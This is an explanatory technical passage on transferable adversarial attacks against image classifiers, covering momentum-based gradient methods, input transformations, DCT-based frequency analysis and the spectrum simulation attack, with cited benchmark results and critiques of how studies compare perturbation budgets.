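# Frequency-domain and structure-preserving attacks for transferable adversarial examples

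## What is a transferable adversarial example, and how is one made?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Typically, a neural network labels a photograph correctly but gives the altered copy a different label, even though a person sees no real difference between the two. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first described the effect. It tentatively explained that such inputs are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet one lies close to virtually every ordinary image.

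Some adversarial examples also fool models other than the one on which they were made. This property, called transferability, matters for security because it means an attacker doesn't need access to the target system. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share of examples that transfer ranges from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors. Much later research has tried to raise that share. Two lines of this research modify the same short algorithm by changing the image while computing the attack. One alters the image's frequency content, and the other alters parts of the picture but keeps its layout.

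### The threat model

The attacker has full access to one classifier, the surrogate model, including its architecture, parameters and gradients. The victim model is a different classifier that the attacker has never seen. Some black-box attacks send the victim many test images and use its outputs to guide the search, but a transfer attack finishes the example on the surrogate before trying it on the victim. The attacker can train the surrogate on the victim's dataset or a similar one.

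According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), adversarial examples transfer because different models learn similar decision boundaries around a given image. A change that crosses one model's boundary therefore often crosses another's.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that transferable untargeted examples were easy to produce, but that targeted examples made with the methods of the time almost never produced the chosen label on another model. They got a large proportion of targeted examples to transfer only by attacking several surrogates at once. The formulas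 and figures below are for untargeted attacks.

The original image is x, its correct label is y, and the adversarial example is x′. The perturbation budget ε is the most the attacker may change any pixel value, usually 16 on the 0–255 scale. With that budget, a pixel value of 100 can become anything from 84 to 116. The constraint is ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where the norm is the largest absolute difference between corresponding pixel values.

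The attack success rate is the percentage of adversarial examples that a model misclassifies. Most papers on the methods use this definition, including *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs transfer attacks under common settings. The rate includes images that the victim would have misclassified without the attack, so many papers test only on images that all their models classify correctly. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter measure called the fooling rate, which is the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim. The two measures are nearly equal when an attack fools the surrogate almost every time, as most of those discussed here do.

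### The basic attack and its momentum

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The gradient ∇J(x, y) of the loss J contains one number for each pixel value, and the sign of that number shows whether raising the pixel value would raise or lower the loss.

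Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that the sign indicates. The iterative version, I-FGSM, goes back to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). It takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient before each:

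xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and x₀ is the original. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each gradient entry, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. Clip sets any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. The step size α is usually ε/T, where T is the total number of steps, so ε = 16 and T = 10 give steps of 1.6.

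Dong and colleagues added momentum, and their MI-FGSM has since become the base on which most later attacks build. It keeps a running total g of the gradients and follows the sign of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The total starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. Setting μ = 0 gives I-FGSM, while the usual setting, μ = 1, keeps the whole total. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and dividing by it puts every step's gradient on the same scale. This is necessary because the gradient's size varies considerably between iterations.

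For example, suppose a pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are in the proportion 3, −1, −1. I-FGSM follows the sign of each gradient, so it moves the pixel up once and down twice, leaving it 1.6 below where it began. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 follows the sign of the running total instead. The totals are in the proportion 3, 2, 1 because the strong first gradient outweighs the two weaker opposing ones, so the pixel moves up three times and ends 4.8 above where it began.

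### Overfitting to the surrogate

I-FGSM is very good at fooling the model it runs on but poor at fooling others. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM images made with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate fooled that model 99.6% of the time. The same images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another, only 7.5% of the time.

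This is usually called overfitting, by analogy with a network that memorises its training data. At each step, I-FGSM moves in the direction that most increases the surrogate's loss at that point, so it settles on a local maximum specific to that network's parameters. This makes its examples less effective against other models. FGSM has the opposite problem. Its single long step assumes that the loss is close to linear over the whole distance, so it fools ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time in the benchmark. But it fools the ViT 11.9% of the time, more often than I-FGSM does.

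Momentum reduces this trade-off. MI-FGSM fools the surrogate 99.9% of the time and VGG-16 57.9%, but the ViT only 14.5%, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Dong and colleagues also measured a gain from momentum in 2017, when the success rate with Inception-v3 as surrogate and Inception-v4 as victim rose from 22.8% for I-FGSM to 48.8% for MI-FGSM.

### Transforming the image before each gradient

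Momentum changes what the attacker does with the gradients. An input transformation changes the image at which the attacker computes them. At each iteration the attacker makes N altered copies of the current image, feeds each to the surrogate, traces each gradient back to the pixels of the unaltered image, and averages:

ḡ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇J(Tᵢ(xₜ), y)

Tᵢ is the transformation that produces the i-th copy. The average ḡ then replaces the plain gradient in the MI-FGSM update. The attacker uses the copies only to compute ḡ, and the victim receives the untransformed image with the perturbation added.

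*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first method of this kind, the diverse input method (DIM). At each iteration, DIM uses one copy of the image. With probability p, usually 0.5, it resizes that copy from 299 pixels wide to a random width from 299 to 329, then pads it with zeros at random positions to 330. Random resizing and padding had previously been used as a defence, because such small changes often make a perturbation ineffective. Xie and colleagues reasoned that it helps to optimise a perturbation on images where the attack tends to fail. The examples transfer best at p = 1, but they fool the surrogate less often than at lower p, because the attack never computes a gradient on the unaltered image.

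In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) noticed that models with defences rely on different regions of an image than ordinary models do, and they wanted perturbations that depended less on exact position. Their translation-invariant method (TIM) aims to raise the loss over many shifted copies of the image at once. Shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction would require 441 gradients per iteration, so they assumed that a small shift barely changes a convolutional network's gradient. The weighted sum over all the shifts then reduces to a single gradient blurred with a small grid of weights W, in which larger shifts get smaller weights, and the attack follows sign(W ∗ ∇J). In practice, TIM computes no shifted copies and only smooths the gradient, which removes fine detail from the perturbation.

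The scale-invariant method (SIM), from *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019), scales an image's pixel values rather than its size. Its five copies, x, x/2, x/4, x/8 and x/16, are therefore progressively darker. To justify this, Lin and colleagues fed 1,000 images to four networks at many brightness levels and found that the average loss stayed roughly stable for scale factors between 0.1 and 1.3. The darkest copy, at about 0.06, falls outside that range.

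Admix adds a small share of another image to each copy of the input. In *Admix*, Wang, He and colleagues (2021) first tried mixup, a training technique that blends two images and their labels, but success on the surrogate fell from 100.0% to 71.8% and transfer to Inception-v4 rose only from 43.6% to 44.2%. They then gave the second image a smaller share and kept only the label of x. Each Admix copy is γ · (x + η · z), where z is an image from another category, η = 0.2, and γ runs through the same brightness factors as in SIM. With η = 0, the method is the same as SIM. Three added images at five brightness levels make fifteen copies per iteration.

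The 2026 benchmark ran all four on top of MI-FGSM, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Swin is a second transformer. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM alone | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| DIM | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| TIM | 97.8 | 57.9 | 38.9 | 15.3 | 19.0 |
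| SIM | 100.0 | 70.2 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 43.5 |
| Admix | 100.0 | 79.9 | 67.7 | 32.5 | 58.2 |

DIM, SIM and Admix all greatly improve transfer while barely reducing success on the surrogate. TIM has almost no effect on transfer to these victims, except on Swin, where it makes transfer worse. However, TIM was designed to evade defences, and it does better against them. Against DiffPure, a defence that cleans each image with a separate generative model before classifying it, TIM has a success rate of 32.3%, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM alone and 20.7% for Admix.

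At the settings in the original papers, ten iterations of an attack take 10 gradient evaluations for DIM or TIM, 50 for SIM and 150 for Admix, so some of Admix's lead may come from its extra computation.

### Why averaging over copies resembles attacking several models

An older way to improve transfer is to attack several surrogates (an ensemble) at once. If one perturbation fools five different networks, it probably exploits something they share, and a sixth network may well share it too. But the attacker has to find or train the five networks.

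Lin and colleagues pointed out that transforming a surrogate's input gives extra models without further training, which they called model augmentation. Given a surrogate f and a transformation T, the function f′(x) = f(T(x)) is also a classifier, since it takes an image and returns a label. It works about as well as f if T is loss-preserving, meaning that the loss on T(x) is about the same as the loss on x. A gradient computed through a transformed copy is exactly the gradient of f′ at the original image, and the average over N copies is exactly the gradient of the average loss over N such classifiers. In the training analogy, the models used to compute the perturbation correspond to the training data, the perturbation to the parameters, and the victims to the test set. More varied models should therefore help the perturbation generalise to the victims.

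The resemblance is limited because the N classifiers share one set of parameters, so anything peculiar to the surrogate that survives the transformations is present in all of them. Averaging losses is also a weaker way to combine models than averaging the networks' raw outputs before computing a single loss, as Dong and colleagues found in their 2017 experiments with real ensembles.

A good transformation therefore has to change the image enough to make the N classifiers differ, because averaging over nearly identical classifiers adds nothing. But if it changes the image too much, the surrogate no longer classifies the copies correctly and the gradients stop being informative. Both families of methods discussed here start from the complaint that earlier transformations changed the image too little. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial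 Attack*, argued that changing the pixels does not produce sufficiently different models, and changed the image's frequencies instead. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability*, objected that existing methods apply one change to the whole image, and applied different changes to different parts.

### The discrete cosine transform

The frequency methods rest on the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a weighted sum of cosine patterns, from coarse to fine. The weights are the image's DCT coefficients. For a square grid of pixel values x, the transform is

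D(x) = A x Aᵀ

where A is a fixed matrix and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The first row of A is constant, and each later row is a cosine that oscillates faster than the one before. Multiplying by A on the left analyses the columns of the image, and multiplying by Aᵀ on the right analyses the rows. A is orthogonal, which means that A Aᵀ is the identity matrix. The transform therefore loses nothing, and x = Aᵀ D(x) A recovers the image exactly. For a colour image, Long and colleagues transform each colour channel separately.

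For a patch of two by two pixels, which is small enough to work by hand, the formula in MathWorks' *Discrete Cosine Transform* gives a matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), each divided by √2. The first row adds neighbouring pixels, and the second subtracts one from the other.

```
pixels x      coefficients D(x)
 8  6            10  2
 4  2             4  0
```

Down the columns, the sums are 12 and 8 and the differences are 4 and 4. Adding and subtracting these across, and dividing by 2 for the two factors of √2, gives the four coefficients:

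- 10, at the upper left, is the average term. It is twice the mean pixel value of 5.
- 2, at the upper right, is the horizontal variation: the left column is brighter than the right.
- 4, at the lower left, is the vertical variation. The top row is brighter than the bottom row, and by a larger margin.
- 0, at the lower right, is the diagonal variation. The two diagonals, 8 + 2 and 6 + 4, have the same sum.

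Larger images follow the same arrangement. The average is in the upper left corner, horizontal frequency rises towards the right and vertical frequency rises towards the bottom. Low frequencies describe smooth areas and large shapes, and high frequencies describe edges, texture and noise. LibreTexts' *Discrete Cosine Transformation* compares a chessboard, which has strong high frequencies, with a blurred photograph, which has weak ones. In a typical photograph, a few coefficients carry most of what a viewer sees. MathWorks demonstrates this by cutting a picture into blocks of 64 pixels and keeping only 10 of the 64 coefficients in each. The picture loses some quality but stays clearly recognisable.

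### Coefficients or regions

Each family replaces T with its own transformation and leaves the rest of the attack unchanged. The frequency family changes the image's frequency coefficients. The spectrum simulation attack (SSA), for instance, rescales them at random and converts the result back into an image before computing the gradient. The structure-preserving family changes regions of the image. For example, the structure invariant attack (SIA) transforms each block separately and leaves the blocks in place. In both families, the budget ε limits the pixel changes in the finished example but not the changes made to the temporary copies.

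In the small patch, halving one coefficient, the vertical variation, from 4 to 2 changes all four pixels, to 7 and 5 in the top row and 5 and 3 in the bottom row. Halving the upper-left pixel from 8 to 4 leaves the other three pixels unchanged but changes all four coefficients, to 8 and 0 in the top row and 2 and −2 in the bottom row.

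## Which image frequencies do transferable attacks exploit?

If different classifiers rely on the same image frequencies, an attacker should concentrate the perturbation in those frequencies. Researchers disagree about which ones they are, with some experiments pointing to high frequencies, some to low ones, and some suggesting that the answer depends on the dataset. Several attacks adopt one of these answers and control the frequencies of the perturbation itself. SSA instead rescales every frequency of temporary copies of the image.

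### Evidence for high frequencies

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) studied CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs in ten classes. They split each image at a cut-off frequency into a low-frequency and a high-frequency version, using the Fourier transform, which, like the DCT, rewrites an image as a sum of waves. They show eight test images for which a trained ResNet-18 labels the original and the high-frequency version correctly but gets the low-frequency version wrong. To a person, the low-frequency version looks almost identical to the original, while the high-frequency version is barely visible. An attacker who alters high-frequency detail could therefore change the network's answer without anyone noticing.

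Eight selected images are enough to show that this can happen, but not that it is common. Wang, Wu and colleagues also trained new networks on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency versions of images, then tested them on ordinary images. Training on low frequencies gave 62% to 77% accuracy, depending on the cut-off. Training on high frequencies gave 9% to 20%, where guessing would give about 10%. All of these networks labelled at least 93% of their training images correctly, so those trained on fine detail had mostly memorised it. This result is mixed for transfer, because two networks may not memorise the same detail.

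Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured sensitivity more directly by adding a single wave of fixed strength to test images and recording the error rate, one frequency at a time. Normally trained networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Both ends of the spectrum also contain information that a classifier can use. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images, the networks reached over 50% accuracy using high-frequency detail that people can hardly see, and over 30% on images that filtering had reduced to blobs of colour.

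In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training made a network far more robust to high-frequency noise but less robust to noise at the lowest frequencies. When the noise occupied only a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the normally trained network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. The same trade-off appeared with more natural kinds of image damage. Adversarial training raised accuracy on images with shot noise, a fine grain, from 68% to 83%, but lowered accuracy on foggy images from 90% to 73%.

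Yin and colleagues then examined adversarial perturbations made with projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of I-FGSM. On the normally trained network, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so they are high-frequency only compared with natural images, whose content is mostly low-frequency. On the adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, much like natural images. Yin and colleagues concluded that defences which remove fine detail, such as JPEG compression, should not be expected to stop an attacker who searches the low frequencies.

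### Evidence for low frequencies

Guo, Frank and Weinberger showed in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) that an attack can succeed while changing only the low-frequency part of an image. This restriction may help either because low frequencies matter more to the classifier or because the attacker has fewer directions to search.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker tried to separate these explanations in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019). They used the DCT to confine perturbations to chosen frequencies and tested them on leading defences from the NeurIPS 2017 competition. If a smaller search space were enough, confining the perturbation to any band should help, but only confining it to low frequencies did. The gain was significant only on defended models, which were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. The defended models' robustness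 seems to depend on the attacker using high frequencies, which fits Yin and colleagues' finding that adversarial training shifts a network's weakness towards low frequencies.

However, Sharma and colleagues found that people could see the low-frequency perturbations at the competition's limit of 16 per pixel. The pixel limit is therefore a poor way to compare the visibility of attacks that use different frequencies.

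The surrogate's training matters as well as the victim's. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) compares perturbations made on two ImageNet networks, one trained normally and one adversarially. Those made on the adversarially trained network had more low-frequency content. An attacker can therefore shift the perturbation towards low frequencies by choosing an adversarially trained surrogate, without using a filter.

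### Does the dataset decide?

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues argue that the relevant frequencies depend on the dataset, and that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon in general. If so, a result from CIFAR-10's tiny images may not hold for ImageNet, and a frequency band that works well on one dataset may be a poor choice on another.

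Even on a single dataset, the answer can depend on how finely one divides the spectrum. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared clean and adversarial images band by band, using a wavelet method that splits an image into a low and a high band, then repeatedly splits each band in the same way. After one split, the high band had changed more, but after further splits, the changes were greatest in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands.

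Their measure, cosine similarity, depends on the size of the perturbation relative to the image content already in the band. Because photographs contain little high-frequency content, a small perturbation there can look like a large change. Yin and colleagues' evenly spread perturbations have the same ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues then built an attack on the bands they had identified. Its success rate averaged 99%, but it queries the victim model, so it provides no evidence about transfer.

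### Attacks that shape the perturbation

Some attackers choose high frequencies to hide the perturbation. In *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) attack a network's internal features rather than its final class scores, so that the attack doesn't depend on a fixed list of classes. Their "low-frequency constraint" limits how much the low frequencies can change, which keeps the perturbation in the high ones. Luo and colleagues report that the examples transfer across architectures and datasets and are harder to see than those of earlier methods. But the constraint is meant to make the perturbation hard to see, so its use is not evidence that high frequencies transfer best.

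The name LFAA (low-frequency adversarial attack) is similarly misleading. In *LFAA*, Wang, Shi and Wang (2023) first replaced the high-frequency detail of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with that of a picture of a bull mastiff. Five networks misclassified between 21.4% and 41.5% of the resulting images, but labeled at most 6.1% as "bull mastiff".

They therefore trained a second network, a generator G, to produce a perturbation for a given image x and target label c. The adversarial example is

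x′ = Clip( G(x, c) + W ∗ x )

where W ∗ x is a blurred copy of the image and Clip keeps every pixel within 16 of the original. Before clipping, the total change is G(x, c) minus the fine detail that the blur removed. LFAA thus strips out some of the image's own texture and adds a pattern that suggests the target, including high-frequency texture. "Low-frequency" describes the blurred image to which the generator's output is added, not the output itself.

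LFAA did well on targeted transfer, which is difficult. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, gave the chosen label to 80.1% of LFAA's examples and 0.4% of MI-FGSM's. Much of that gap comes from using a trained generator, so C-GSP, an earlier attack with the same generator architecture, is a fairer comparison. It reached 55.2%. LFAA's lead over C-GSP was smaller on Inception-ResNet-v2 (15.2% to 11.5%), and with VGG-19 as surrogate, LFAA did worse than C-GSP on Inception-v4 (7.7% to 11.7%). A medium blur gave the best average, and stronger blurring sharply reduced transfer to two of the victim models.

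Centralized perturbation selects frequencies during the attack instead of fixing a band in advance. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Centralized Perturbation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2023) start from an ordinary attack such as MI-FGSM and add two operations to each iteration. They first convert the perturbation into one brightness channel and two colour channels, apply the DCT, and use a binary mask to set some of the coefficients to zero. They then update the mask using the surrogate's gradient, to keep the frequencies that most increase the loss. By default, the mask keeps 90% of the coefficients in the brightness channel and 5% in each colour channel, or a third overall.

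Wu and colleagues report an average transfer gain of 11.7% over five base attacks. They also tested simpler masks, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate model. The figures are the percentages of examples that fooled three normally trained victim models.

| Frequencies kept in MI-FGSM | ResNet-152 | VGG-11 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44.6 | 43.0 | 10.3 |
| Random, chosen once | 37.0 | 52.1 | 9.4 |
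| Lowest | 50.3 | 63.1 | 11.9 |
| Chosen during the attack | 50.7 | 65.7 | 12.0 |

Keeping only the highest frequencies reduced most success rates to zero. The fixed low band performs almost as well as the adaptive mask, so most of the benefit seems to come from using low frequencies rather than from choosing coefficients for each image.

The comparison with unmodified MI-FGSM is unequal, though, because Wu and colleagues divide the pixel limit by the fraction of coefficients kept to compensate for the deleted ones. With a third kept, their attack may change a pixel three times as much as the baseline. Under the usual definition of ε, this is a larger budget, although they describe it as the same. Comparisons among the masks are probably fairer, since they all delete coefficients.

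### The Gabor-frame attack

In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) limit a weighted combination of a perturbation's frequency patterns instead of limiting each pixel separately. They criticize earlier frequency attacks for transforming the image to compute a gradient but still enforcing a limit on pixels, so the limit doesn't reflect the transform.

A frame is a set of patterns that can be combined to build any image. It is overcomplete when it contains more patterns than it needs, so that some overlap. The DCT has only as many patterns as there are pixels, so it is not overcomplete. In a Gabor frame, each pattern is a wave multiplied by a window, a smooth bump that fades towards its ends. Sliding the window along a row of pixels and changing the frequency of the wave gives the full set. A Gabor coefficient therefore describes both where a pattern occurs and how fast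 it oscillates, whereas a DCT coefficient describes a wave across the whole image.

Let δ be the perturbation, and let ψ₁ to ψ_N be the N patterns. Kouni and colleagues require

Σᵢ dᵢ · |⟨ψᵢ, δ⟩|² ≤ ε²

where ⟨ψᵢ, δ⟩ measures how much of pattern i the perturbation contains. The weight dᵢ prevents overlapping patterns from counting the same change too many times:

dᵢ = 1 / ( τ + |Σⱼ ⟨ψᵢ, ψⱼ⟩| / (N − 1) )

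The sum measures how strongly pattern i overlaps with the others, so a pattern that overlaps heavily gets a small weight. The tiny constant τ prevents division by zero.

In terms of pixels, the limit is δᵀMδ ≤ ε², where the matrix M combines the patterns and their weights. It allows every perturbation inside an ellipsoid (a stretched or flattened ball) rather than the cube allowed by the usual pixel limit. The ellipsoid is longer in directions where M is smaller.

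At each iteration, the attack computes the surrogate's gradient, multiplies it by the inverse of M to find the steepest direction under the new norm, and takes a step. If the step leaves the ellipsoid, the attack moves the perturbation to the nearest point inside it:

δ′ = (I + 2λM)⁻¹ δ

I is the identity matrix. A numerical search finds the one value of λ that puts the result exactly on the boundary. Suppose there are two directions, with weights 4 and 1 in M, and that ε² = 5. The perturbation (5, 2) has a weighted size of 4 · 25 + 1 · 4 = 104, far above the limit of 5. With λ = 0.5, the projection shrinks the heavily weighted direction more, dividing the first component by 5 and the second by 2. This gives (1, 1), whose weighted size is exactly 5.

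Kouni and colleagues prove that this projection is correct and present the attack as the solution to an optimisation problem. Their proof does not cover the search for the highest loss, which can stop at a local maximum, as it can in any attack on a neural network.

They tested transfer between normally trained models and between models from RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended classifiers. The baselines were AutoAttack, a combination of attacks used to measure robustness, and F-PGD, a version of PGD that uses the Fourier transform. The table below gives success rates in per cent, averaged over all pairs in which the surrogate and victim are different models. The first figure in each cell is for a pixel budget of 4 on ImageNet or 8 on CIFAR-100 (a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10), and the second is for twice that budget.

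| Attack | ImageNet, normal | ImageNet, RobustBench | CIFAR-100, normal | CIFAR-100, RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor frame | 74.5 / 75.4 | 63.4 / 63.5 | 96.5 / 96.9 | 85.1 / 83.8 |
| AutoAttack | 33.6 / 44.0 | 30.9 / 41.6 | 90.1 / 89.6 | 44.4 / 64.9 |
| F-PGD | 32.8 / 42.7 | 32.1 / 39.7 | 74.2 / 77.6 | 46.0 / 58.5 |

These differences are large, but the budgets may not be comparable. Kouni and colleagues size their ellipsoid to have the same volume as the baselines' pixel cube, but regions of equal volume can allow very different pixel changes. With two pixels and a limit of ±4 on each, the allowed region is a square with an area of 64. An ellipse that extends 40 from its center in one direction and about 0.5 in the other has the same area, yet allows a change ten times as large. An image has many thousands of pixel values, so its ellipsoid can be stretched far more, and an attack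 will search for the directions that allow the largest changes.

The table gives some reason to suspect this. Doubling the budget raises AutoAttack's transfer on ImageNet by more than 10 points but the Gabor attack's by less than 1, which would make sense if the Gabor attack could already make larger changes than it needed. Knowing the largest and average pixel changes would help settle this, but Kouni and colleagues report only image-quality scores for a few example pictures, on which their attack scores better than the baselines.

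Kouni and colleagues compared their attack with AutoAttack, which is built to break the model it runs on, but not with MI-FGSM, DIM or SSA. Their experiments therefore don't show that their attack transfers better than those three.

The results also don't identify a vulnerable frequency band. For ImageNet, the frame places its window at each of the 224 positions along a row. With the published settings, its definition yields only two frequencies, a constant and a wave that alternates from one pixel to the next, which makes 448 patterns for 224 pixels. It's hard to attribute the high transfer rates to a close match with the frequencies that classifiers use when the choice of frequencies is this coarse.

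### Perturbations made in a latent space

An attack can also use an image generator to constrain the perturbation. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The encoder compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. The attack changes the code rather than the pixels. In each of 150 steps, it decodes the image, applies four random combinations of resizing and cropping, and adjusts the code to raise the surrogate's average loss. Every ten steps, it also smooths the change to the code.

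Shaar and colleagues measured the spectrum of the perturbations on 100 images. They took the Fourier transform of the difference between each adversarial image and its original, then averaged the power at each distance from zero frequency. The latent attack's power was more concentrated at low frequencies than that of the pixel-space attacks, and it fell off faster towards high frequencies.

The examples also transferred well. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, their average success rate over nine models, including the surrogate, was 89.9%, compared with 83.4% for P2FA, the best competing attack. The advantage came from the vision transformers. On ViT, the latent attack succeeded 71.3% of the time, and the best competitor 49.5%. P2FA did better on most of the convolutional models, such as VGG-16, where it succeeded 98.2% of the time and the latent attack 92.8%.

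Shaar and colleagues attribute the transfer to low frequencies, but the latent attack also makes larger changes. It enforces its nominal pixel budget of 16 only with a penalty in the loss. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how close two images are, and it is at least 24.05 decibels for any image that stays within 16 of its original at every pixel. The latent attack averaged 22.26 decibels with ResNet-50 as surrogate, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 per pixel value. With VGG-16, the surrogate with the highest transfer (98.4%), it averaged 18.75, or a typical change of about 29. Varying the nominal budget from 4 to 32 left the average success rate between 89.5% and 89.9%, so the penalty has little effect.

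One of their own tests also provides contrary evidence. Stronger smoothing of the latent code lowered average transfer from 97.8% to 82.3%, although it should make a perturbation even more low-frequency. Smoothing also brought the images closer to the originals, so the test can't separate the effect of losing fine detail from the effect of weakening the perturbation overall. It does show that a smoother perturbation doesn't necessarily transfer better.

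### How much of the disagreement remains

These findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Wang, Wu and colleagues studied what information a network can use, Yin and colleagues which noise disturbs it, and Sharma and colleagues which perturbations fool it within a pixel limit. A network can use fine detail and react strongly to noise there, even if perturbing that detail isn't the best way to fool other networks.

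How the victim model was trained explains more of the remaining conflict between findings than anything else. Noise tests, the spectra of perturbations and attacks on competition defences all indicate that adversarial training makes high frequencies less useful to an attacker and low frequencies more useful. Training doesn't explain why Sharma and colleagues found no significant low-frequency gain on undefended models, while Wu and colleagues found gains on several. Wu and colleagues allowed larger pixel changes, which may account for the difference.

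It is less clear how much the dataset affects which frequencies a network is sensitive to. Yin and colleagues found much the same pattern in normally trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which suggests that the dataset alone does not determine them. But Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, computed the Fourier transform of networks' input gradients and found that these frequencies depend on the dataset, training method and architecture.

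In a transfer attack, the attacker may know the dataset but usually doesn't know the victim's architecture or how it was trained. Low frequencies are the better choice if the victim is likely to be adversarially trained. No single band is safe against an unknown victim, which favors varying all of them, as SSA does.

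## How does the spectrum simulation attack work?

Before each step, the spectrum simulation attack (SSA) makes 20 copies of the image and multiplies every DCT coefficient in each copy by a separate random factor. Long and colleagues arrived at this design by comparing how sensitive different networks are to each frequency.

### The spectrum saliency map

For this comparison they defined the spectrum saliency map, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's DCT coefficients instead of its pixels:

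S = ∂J(IDCT(D(x)), y) / ∂D(x)

IDCT, the inverse transform, turns coefficients back into pixels. When an entry in S is large, whether positive or negative, changing the strength of its cosine pattern has a large effect on the loss.

Long and colleagues averaged these maps over all their test images for four networks (Inception-v3, Inception-v4, ResNet-152 and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2), and the averages look clearly different. They explain the difference by saying that networks respond to similar regions of a picture, because the object is in the same place for all of them, but rely on different frequencies to classify it. If so, an attacker who wants one surrogate to stand in for many should vary the frequencies.

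The map contains the same information as the ordinary pixel gradient, though. Because the DCT is orthogonal,

S = A ∇J(x, y) Aᵀ = D(∇J(x, y))

which is simply the DCT of the pixel gradient. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Information Consistency in Frequency and Spatial Domain for Adversarial Attacks*, go the other way: they compute the gradient with respect to the coefficients and apply the inverse transform. With an orthogonal DCT, this returns the pixel gradient exactly. Two networks therefore have different saliency maps for an image only if their pixel gradients differ too.

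The DCT makes averages over many images meaningful because each entry describes the same property in every image. The upper-left entry, for example, always represents overall brightness, whereas a given pixel may show a bird in one photograph and sky in the next.

Long, Zhang and colleagues further argue in *Supplementary Material for “Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack”* that pixel gradients are an unreliable guide to how models differ. As evidence, they show that flipping an image from left to right greatly changes the map of pixel gradients but hardly changes the spectrum saliency map. This is mostly because a flip only reverses the sign of every second column of DCT coefficients. In the small patch with rows 8, 6 and 4, 2, it changes the coefficients from 10, 2, 4, 0 to 10, −2, 4, 0. The example shows that the saliency map is insensitive to position, but that doesn't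 make it a better measure of how two networks differ.

### Noise and a random mask

SSA makes each copy with the transformation

T(x) = IDCT( D(x + ξ) ⊙ M )

where ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The noise ξ is an independent Gaussian value for each pixel, with a standard deviation σ of 16. The mask M contains one random factor for each DCT coefficient, drawn uniformly between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ. With the usual ρ = 0.5, the factors range from 0.5 to 1.5.

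Here is the transformation applied to the small patch, without noise and with one possible mask:

```
pixels x    coefficients    mask M      product    new pixels
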